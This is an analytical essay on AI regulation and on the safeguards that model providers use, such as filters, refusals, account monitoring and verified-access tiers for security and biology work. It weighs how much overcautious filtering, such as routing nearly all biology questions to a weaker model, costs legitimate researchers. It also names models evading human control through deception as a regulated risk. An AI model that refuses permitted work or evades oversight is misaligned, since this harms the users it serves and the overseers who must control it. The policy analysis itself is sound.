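The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, lists nine practices that the law bans. They include social scoring, "emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions" and, since December 2026, apps that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Other uses are legal but count as high-risk, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or helping decide who gets a loan. Both the developer of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it have legal duties. For example, the developer must manage the system's risks and document how it works, and the organisation must have a competent person oversee it.

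A rule on uses can separate activities that depend on the same ability. A vaccination chatbot and a romance scam both need patient, persuasive conversation, but the EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation covers the scam and not an honest vaccination campaign. The Act also bans using AI to read emotions at work, except for medical or safety purposes, so the same software can be legal or illegal depending on why an employer installs it.

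The main weakness is that someone has to think of a use before the law can list it. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant whose ordering chatbot starts answering questions about allergies, a use that isn't on the high-risk list. The Commission can add uses, but the danger may become obvious only after someone has been hurt. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, so it doesn't apply to using AI to choose bombing targets.

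Enforcement works best against employers, banks and public authorities, which are easy to find and have reputations to protect. A criminal gang that ignores fraud law will probably ignore the AI Act too. The Act's ban on manipulation may still be useful against a legitimate company that sells a deceptive product.

### Rules on models

The Act also regulates general-purpose models directly, before anyone has chosen a use for them. Developers must document how their models work. Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines mainly by "high-impact capabilities". As adopted in 2024, Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computational operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

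Regulating the model deals with its wide range of uses much better than a list of uses does, because regulators don't have to predict what millions of customers will ask for. It also puts the burden on the company that knows most about the model and can still change it. But that company may know little about the hospital or school that later installs the model, so rules on models can't replace rules on uses.

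The compute threshold is a substitute for directly measuring what a model can do, and it creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers just as capable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable, describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

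### Why lawmakers count computation

For a standard language model, training takes roughly

*6 × parameters × tokens*

operations. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That exceeds the EU's threshold but not the 10^26 that New York uses.

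Models generally make fewer prediction errors, and many of their abilities improve, as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Both changes require more computation, so the amount used in training is a reasonable guide to overall ability. A developer can also calculate that amount before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. And a high threshold exempts small companies and university laboratories, which can't afford the thousands of chips needed to reach it.

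The connection between computation and ability weakens as training methods improve. Suppose researchers cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, below both thresholds. Meanwhile, companies that keep spending more on computing would push many unremarkable models above the thresholds.

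Developers can also make a model more capable without a large training run of their own. Many recent models do better when they use more computation to answer a question, and training thresholds don't count that computation. A company can train a small model on a larger one's answers. The EU Act's introductory notes partly cover this by counting the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data. New York's definition includes the developer's later modifications to an existing model but doesn't mention the computation used to produce another model's answers.

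Lawmakers can respond by adjusting the threshold, which the Commission can do without a new act of parliament. But lowering it far enough to cover small specialised tools would also cover a vast number of harmless models.

### Rules on capabilities

President Biden took a different approach in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, worked in a wide range of contexts, and performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples:

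- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws;
- evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using the dangerous ability. Companies building such models had to tell the federal government about their training plans, safety tests and protections against model theft.

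The definition suits abilities whose good and bad uses are inseparable, because it doesn't require deciding which use is the real one. A model that finds and exploits software flaws would count even if most of its users were repairing programs. However, ordinary failures, such as turning down qualified job applicants or giving bad medical advice, would not by themselves make a model meet the definition.

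A rule on capabilities is also hard to apply. Even the largest laboratory trial with beginners left open whether AI had slightly hindered or greatly helped them. Officials and a company's lawyers could argue for years over whether a model "substantially" lowers a barrier. The order left the Commerce Department to work out technical conditions for reporting. Until then, it relied on counting computation, and companies had to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

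President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (Mondaq, 2026), but he returned to the idea in June 2026 with the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the new order has officials measure models' cyber abilities with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models".

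A test is better evidence of an ability than the size of a training run. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for companies to train a model to pass, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is any good. Trump's AI order covers only cyber abilities, and participation is voluntary. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause stating that the order doesn't authorise "mandatory governmental licensing".

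### The drug-discovery program as a test case

None of these rules would have applied to the generator that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in 2021, even if they had existed then and its owner's location had not mattered. The owner is American, and the EU Act generally applies to a foreign company only if its system, or the system's output, enters the EU.

| Rule | What triggers it | Does the program qualify? |
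|---|---|---|
| EU Act: uses | A use on the banned or high-risk list | No, neither list includes designing medicines or poisons |
| EU Act: models | A general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | No, it does one kind of task and is far too small |
| Executive Order 14110 | A large, broad model with a dangerous ability | No, it has the ability but not the size or breadth |

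The thresholds are far too high to cover the generator. A server with eight processors, each performing 10^14 useful operations a second, would carry out about 2 × 10^21 operations in a month, and the EU's threshold is nearly 5,000 times higher. The executive order's lower threshold for biological models wouldn't have covered the generator either, because it learned from chemical structures instead of biological sequences.

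An older rule on use is more relevant. Countries that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention must forbid people to develop or make chemical weapons, whatever tools they use. A poisoner who synthesised one of the molecules would clearly break that law, but someone who only generated a list of them may not. The convention also allows work on protection against chemical weapons, which fairly describes the team's purpose. The ban therefore distinguishes well between the team and a poisoner, but it doesn't require anyone to secure the software beforehand.

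A law could avoid the gap by naming the capability and dropping the conditions on size and breadth. But if it covered every model that predicts toxicity, it would include the safety checks of almost every drug company. A narrower law could cover only programs that generate new molecules and can search for extreme toxicity. Even that would probably include many ordinary drug-design tools, because any generator that avoids toxicity can be reversed to seek it. The law would have to limit itself to duties a small company could meet, such as controlling access to the software and keeping a record of searches.

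Rules on large models could still help indirectly. In the experiment on rebuilding biology tools, the best AI coding agent matched a published molecule-design program. The finished tool would fall below the EU's threshold, but a leading general model capable of building it may well exceed the threshold. The general model's developer would then have to consider whether the model could build dangerous tools.

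### The law in December 2026

The EU's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The rules on high-risk uses have been delayed. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies need. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, then postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. In October 2026 the standards bodies published the first of the missing standards, on quality management.

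In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls these changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. The delay also gives companies another year or more to use AI in hiring and lending before the Act's main safeguards for those uses apply.

For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks in their most advanced models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They therefore test for particular capabilities, although the law itself is triggered by the amount of computation used to train a model. Following the Code doesn't give companies a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. Only official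 standards can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any for these models.

In the United States, the states have legislated first. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and an Illinois law will follow in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The main duties in California's law apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

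New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment uses the same computation and revenue thresholds as California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have the main duties, while the EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

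RAISE covers only very large disasters. A "catastrophic risk" must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Ten thousand separate frauds of $10,000 each would not qualify, although together they would cost $100 million. The theft of a model's weights is itself a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury.

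The definition of catastrophic risk is partly based on uplift, because it excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can't claim this exclusion just because a competitor's model gives the same answer. That rule keeps risk from building up unnoticed when each release is compared only with the one before.

Congress could override these laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed blocking state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger measure that would also override state AI laws. Their draft would require developers to design their most advanced models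 with the aim of preventing catastrophes (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The senators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

For now, federal testing of advanced models depends mainly on cooperation. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

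### Supervising how companies manage risk

Coglianese and Crum doubt that regulators can write detailed technical rules for general models. Designs change quickly, and engineers can't reproduce even one trained model exactly. Rules that set a required result, such as a maximum error rate, can work where AI is used for a single clear task. Publishing test scores may help buyers compare products, but companies may learn to score well without making their products much safer.

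They therefore favour "management-based regulation", which requires each company to plan how it will find and control its own risks. Food regulators already use this approach. A cannery must work out where contamination could occur, monitor those points and correct any failures, but the government doesn't design its production line. An AI developer would study how people might use its model, test it, record any problems and revise its plan as new ones appeared. Government inspectors or outside auditors would check both the plan and whether the company followed it.

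RAISE comes close to this. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, use outside assessors, secure unreleased models and respond to incidents. The law uses computation to decide which companies need a plan, but lets each company set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This combines some advantages of regulating models and regulating capabilities, though how well it works depends heavily on the quality of the plan.

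A lighter planning duty might also have helped with the toxic molecules. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had never considered how someone might misuse its generator, and a law requiring it to describe possible misuses would have forced it to do so. But a criminal using a copy of the same software would ignore that requirement.

The EU's experience shows how hard such plans are to supervise. In October 2026 GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers have wide discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risk. They use different methods, comparison groups and formats, so officials struggle to compare their results. One company might measure its model against internet search and another against an existing AI model. The second could then report less uplift even if its model were more dangerous.

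GovAI, a research organisation, also found that evaluations focus on ordinary public releases and less consistently cover programmes that give trusted users special access. That is a serious omission, because those users may be trained scientists, who have a better chance of success than beginners. Officials also have little information about how companies monitor and respond to new biological dangers.

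The report makes nine recommendations, including that companies report uplift in a standard format, test how well their safeguards resist misuse, and state in advance what they will do if a model reaches a given level of capability. Companies would remain free to manage their own risks, and officials would have a basis for comparison. Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, or on a revised Code.

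Management-based regulation needs regulators who can recognise a bad plan, because the company knows far more about its model and has a commercial reason to find it safe. Coglianese and Crum say regulators will need money, technical tools and talented staff, and warn that companies' efforts may slacken without continued oversight. A government that can't provide that oversight might do better with a few simple prohibitions, which take less expertise to enforce, though they would not cover many of the risks of a general model.

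New York is only starting to build that capacity. In September 2026, little more than three months before the law takes effect, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI oversight office (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state's attorney general added a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Large developers must normally send the oversight office a summary every three months of any catastrophic risks they have found in using their models internally. The summaries are confidential, and the office's first public report isn't due until 2028, so for at least a year outsiders will have little evidence of how well the office understands them.

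## What can the provider of a model control, and what does it cost legitimate users?

Regulators who supervise a company's safety plan depend on safeguards that the company chooses and runs. The provider of a hosted model has five main safeguards. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter requests and answers, monitor accounts, and reserve some abilities for verified users. Each can stop some misuse but also gets in the way of legitimate users.

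Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, called this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They suggested estimating it by multiplying two ratios:

*value ratio = (misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)*

*targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)*

The product equals the harm a control prevents divided by the benefit it destroys. Ignoring the cost of running it, a control does more good than damage when the product is above 1.

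Anderljung and Hazell expected restrictions on models to be poorly targeted. The provider acts long before any harm occurs and knows little about the circumstances, which are more visible to an email filter or a police officer. They concluded that such restrictions are justified when later measures don't work well enough, the potential harm is large, and the provider can find a reasonably targeted method.

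### Leaving out data and training refusals

A provider can weaken a capability itself by leaving material out of the training data. OpenAI, for example, removed violent and sexual images from the data for its image generator DALL-E 2, which made the model worse at producing such images for anyone. This method works well when few legitimate users need the ability, and it doesn't require the provider to judge who is asking or why.

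That is also its main drawback, because the provider can't make exceptions. If a model has never learned how a dangerous virus behaves, neither an attacker nor a vaccine researcher can get that knowledge from it. More than 100 scientists have nevertheless called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In computer security, repair and attack draw on the same skill, so it is hard to see what a developer could leave out.

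Training a model to refuse leaves the capability in place and changes when the model uses it. Whether the model refuses can depend only on the context that appears in the conversation. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a network. The question could come from a criminal or from a security tester hired by the network's owner. The tester can explain that the owner hired them, but a criminal can make the same claim. Refusals therefore mostly burden people whose ordinary work sounds like a crime.

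### Filtering requests and answers

A filter is a separate program that checks what a user asks or what the model is about to answer. It also acts on context, and the provider can change it without retraining the model. Filters in 2023 were crude. DALL-E 2 rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, and Anderljung and Hazell expected filters on image generators to block many more innocent requests than harmful ones.

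When misuse is rare, even an accurate filter blocks far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests in a sensitive field, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore blocks 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so less than 1% of the requests it blocks are malicious.

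Now suppose the provider verifies the people who make 90% of the legitimate requests and exempts them from the filter. The filter then checks only 99,990 legitimate requests, and wrongful blocks fall to about 1,000.

| | Filter for everyone | Verified users exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests stopped | 95 | 95 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Harm per malicious request at which the filter breaks even, if a legitimate answer is worth $10 | about $1,050 | about $105 |

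Whether $1,050 is a high threshold depends on the field. Many attempts at petty fraud would cause less expected harm than that. But a request that adds a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion disaster has an expected cost of $10,000, so the filter is worth having for such requests even without verification.

The figures in the second column hold only if verification never lets in anyone malicious. If five of the 100 malicious requests came from verified people, the filter would stop about 90 of the other 95, and those five would face no filter. They might also be the most dangerous, since checks on professional credentials favor skilled people.

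A provider can also make each mistake less harmful by offering something less than a full answer. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, which it released in June 2026. When a filter detects a sensitive request, the less capable Claude Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked in this way. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes the swift backlash from AI researchers.

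Anthropic's reason was that, by its own assessments, Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift" in biology. In May 2025 it had said only that it couldn't rule out such a danger in its latest model at the time. Perfecting the filter before release would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The change most helped people who wanted to understand a blood test or study for an exam. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional researchers and drug developers therefore couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their work. To keep a safety margin, the filter also still blocked some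 questions that were very probably harmless.

The 85% figure is the best public evidence of how much a provider can improve a filter in two months, but it doesn't measure how many researchers were wrongly refused, because it includes requests that Anthropic meant to block. It also doesn't show how much worse the substitute answers were. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many legitimate scientists their safeguards obstruct, though OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

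Filters, like the other safeguards, are imperfect, and determined people sometimes get around them.

### Monitoring accounts

Monitoring an account's requests over time is mainly a control on the user, but it is also a control on the scale of use when the warning sign is a high number of requests. A provider can limit scale more directly by capping how many requests an account may make.

Combining requests would make a filter far more accurate if its mistakes were independent of one another, but they aren't. Suppose the provider investigates an account once the filter from the invented example has flagged three of its first five sensitive requests. If the mistakes were independent, this rule would pick out 99.9% of accounts that made only malicious requests and about one in 100,000 legitimate accounts. But a virologist asks similar questions all day, and a filter that wrongly flags one will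 probably flag the next. A 1% error rate can therefore mean that a few professionals are blocked constantly while most users never notice the filter.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse it had detected, including several biological cases. It said it had disrupted the activity in every case, strengthened its defences and, where appropriate, told the authorities and other companies. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who directs biological policy at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, finds this encouraging and considers the risks manageable. Anthropic's report is good evidence that some people try to misuse models, but weaker evidence that monitoring works, because a company can't report the cases it missed.

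A provider may know little about users' intentions when it blocks them. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, describes a group of researchers who evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their work. Anthropic closed their access without knowing whether they wanted to make a dangerous pathogen. Scientists in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its models might have an innocent reason to disguise their location, though it is harder to think of one for disguising the research. Blocking the group may have taken a research tool from innocent scientists, but waiting for proof could have been disastrous if they weren't innocent.

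Monitoring also somewhat reduces honest users' privacy, because the provider has to keep records of what they asked. Anderljung and Hazell add that detection works best when its details are secret, just as speed cameras work best when drivers don't know where they are. Secrecy makes it harder for a wrongly suspended user to find out what looked suspicious and to contest the decision.

### Verified access for security work

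The largest change in providers' methods since 2023 has been a move from judging requests to judging the people who make them. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. Anthropic began with a small group of partners in Project Glasswing and opened a broader scheme in October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's public models "block most cyber work", so security professionals need another form of access.

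Tiered access acts on the user and, where a tier limits the number of people, on scale. Both companies sort security work by how closely it resembles an attack:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Checking suspected flaws, studying malicious software, responding to break-ins | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Simulated attacks with the owner's permission | Organisations, for up to 75 people |
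| Anthropic, Specialized | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Much the same as Anthropic's Defense tier | Organisations and individual adults |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security tests with permission, and research on flaws | Organisations |

Higher tiers require more evidence from applicants. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual who wants Defense access must show a government photo ID, describe the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. An established testing firm that wants Red Team access needs proof such as a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work.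 Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but heavy demand has slowed reviews. It reviews each Specialized application with the US government and sets no deadline.

Approval doesn't remove every restriction. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier, and warns that its filters may sometimes block permitted work. It normally requires approved users to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI leaves the relaxed safeguards off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects. A company with two hundred programmers and five security testers can therefore give the extra abilities only to the testers.

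These schemes don make the helpful and harmful uses separable. A Red Team user can have a model write a working attack, and only the user's permission to test the target makes that attack legitimate. The provider checks this permission mainly by asking organisations to confirm that somebody with authority over the target has approved each test. A dishonest organisation could lie, but it would first have to pass the identity checks, and it would leave a record that investigators could use.

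Anthropic also lets people use a powerful model's results without directing the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a finished item, such as an alert or a suggested patch. Customers can have their own code scanned but can't ask the model to exploit the flaws it finds. This method controls the context of use by fixing the task in advance. For a hospital that only wants its software repaired, it may work better than any access tier, because the hospital doesn't need an expert to operate the model. A patch still reveals something about the flaw it repairs, but customers who scan their own code learn mostly about their own weaknesses.

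### Verified access for biology

Both companies run separate programs for biologists. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals its most capable models with safeguards that allow more biological work. Approval for security work doesn't carry over, so the ordinary biology filter still applies to a trusted software tester. This is sensible, because being good at computer security doesn't show that someone needs help with virology.

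OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers vetted organisations that use OpenAI's general models. The applicant must have a verifiable affiliation, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The institution must name someone to watch for threats from its own staff and report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. It must also agree to cover OpenAI's costs if use that breaks the terms causes damage to a third party, unless it is a government body that the law forbids to agree to this.

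These conditions address a weakness of credential checks, which will approve a skilled biologist who means harm. Colleagues and a supervisor are much more likely than a distant company to notice that something is wrong. The promise to pay for damage gives the institution a financial reason to watch for problems.

A further tier covers GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for biology. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) that it judges applicants by the public benefit of their research, their safety oversight and the security of their computer systems. Its special access programme for life sciences allows more detailed answers in sensitive areas but still blocks anything associated with making weapons. Even the most trusted customers therefore face some limits, which is reasonable because misuse at a trusted laboratory is less likely but still possible.

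### Who is left out

A provider can't verify users' intentions, so it checks things it hopes accompany good intentions, such as nationality, an employer or a paid account. People who fail these checks lose access whether or not they are dangerous.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately check who its users were, according to Techzine, so on 12 June it withdrew both models from all customers, including Americans. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reports that officials had worked with Anthropic in the meantime on the model's "alignment" with US interests.

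For those 18 days the control was about as badly targeted as possible, because it blocked legitimate users as thoroughly as malicious ones. Better identity checks would have spared Americans but not fixed the underlying problem. A person's nationality is some evidence of whether they might work for a rival government, but very little evidence of whether they are a criminal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of people who use AI. At an international university, that would mean treating members of the same laboratory differently depending on their nationality.

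Restricting access by location can exclude people in the same way. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to US organisations in April and extended it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, so a vaccine laboratory in Nairobi or Paris had to wait nearly five months.

An employer is better evidence than a passport that a user is legitimate, because it can supervise its staff and has a reputation to lose. But some valuable security researchers work alone. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic takes individual applications for the tiers that allow simulated attacks, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. OpenAI's lower tier doesn't relax the safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so independent researchers generally have to use them with the same restrictions as the public. Anthropic's lowest tier does include its newest Mythos model. Access for biology is stricter still,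 since OpenAI requires an institution, which an amateur or a scientist between jobs doesn't have.

Money affects access less directly. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval, so a rich criminal can't simply pay for access. But poor applicants still face obstacles. Anthropic's security programme excludes people on its free plan, and the cheapest paid plan includes Mythos only for an extra charge. Professional certificates, background checks and secure computer systems also cost money, and large companies can afford them more easily than a volunteer who maintains open-source software. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security and offers a discounted plan to academic and non-profit laboratories. Credits make a model cheaper to use, but applicants may still lack the certificate or employer they need to qualify.

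Verification also requires people to hand over sensitive information. Techzine reports that Anthropic may store a scan of a consumer's identity document, a photograph and facial measurements, depending on the verification method. A human rights activist who wants to check a phone for spyware may have good reason not to give this information to any company.

A provider could admit more of these people by accepting other kinds of evidence. An independent researcher might show a history of responsibly reported flaws, as Anthropic already allows some firms to do, and an unaffiliated biologist might work under an institution's supervision. Each new route would also give impostors another way in, so the provider would have to weigh the value of the added users against the risk, as it does when it adjusts a filter.

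### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this control. Anderljung and Hazell point out that people with full access to a model can usually disable its filters and usage limits. Such users can also retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse. Once people have copies, the developer has no accounts to monitor or close, so it can't restrict use based on the context, the user or the scale of use.

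Control over capability lasts longer. If the developer leaves material out of the training data, every copy starts without it, although someone who has the material can add it through further training. Anderljung and Hazell also mention a technique that marks every image from a particular copy of an image generator. Investigators could then trace misuse to whoever received that copy, but the mark would not prevent the misuse. Websites that distribute models could refuse to host a dangerous one. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by distributors, developers and governments might contribute to an attack.

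Open-weight models are already in commercial use. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was using Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Customers have good reasons to want open models. A small firm can adapt one without asking a provider's permission, and competition from free models puts pressure on the prices of hosted ones. A clinic that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone, and it can't lose the model overnight, as Fable 5's customers did in June. An open model may also be the only capable tool available to researchers whom verified-access schemes exclude because of their nationality or employer.

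Outside researchers who have the weights can also study how a model produces its answers, test which safeguards survive further training, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same system. Anderljung and Hazell, who favour restrictions in some cases, accept that limiting academics' access could seriously weaken society's ability to scrutinise powerful models.

Defenders of open release also argue that one more open model adds little risk, because much of what it can explain is already in books and on the internet, a dangerous plan still has to succeed in the physical world, and criminals can already use earlier open models. This argument is persuasive when the new model is clearly weaker than those already available for download, but less so when it would be the first of its strength without safeguards. Comparing such a model with the best hosted models would understate its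 risk, because hosted models refuse many dangerous requests.

The argument about added risk also depends on a forecast of what people will find in the model, and the developer cannot correct a bad forecast after an open release. Anthropic could start with a filter that blocked too much and relax it after two months. A provider that starts with too weak a filter can tighten it the same day, but a developer cannot change the copies of the weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A developer that is unsure can therefore offer a hosted model first and publish the weights later, when it knows more about how people use and misuse the model. The excluded users lose some months of access, which is a substantial loss if the model turns out to be harmless.

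Restraint by one company achieves less if another soon publishes an equally capable model. It may still give defenders some time, which was Anthropic's aim in Project Glasswing. Anderljung and Hazell argue that even an imperfect barrier reduces the number of people who can do harm, since few criminals can train their own model. That argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is when criminals can download a strong model instead.

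Some American politicians want to keep Chinese models out of government work and encourage American open-weight models instead. This could reduce dependence on a rival country, but it would have little effect on misuse. Criminals could still download the Chinese models, and American models with published weights would be just as hard to recall.
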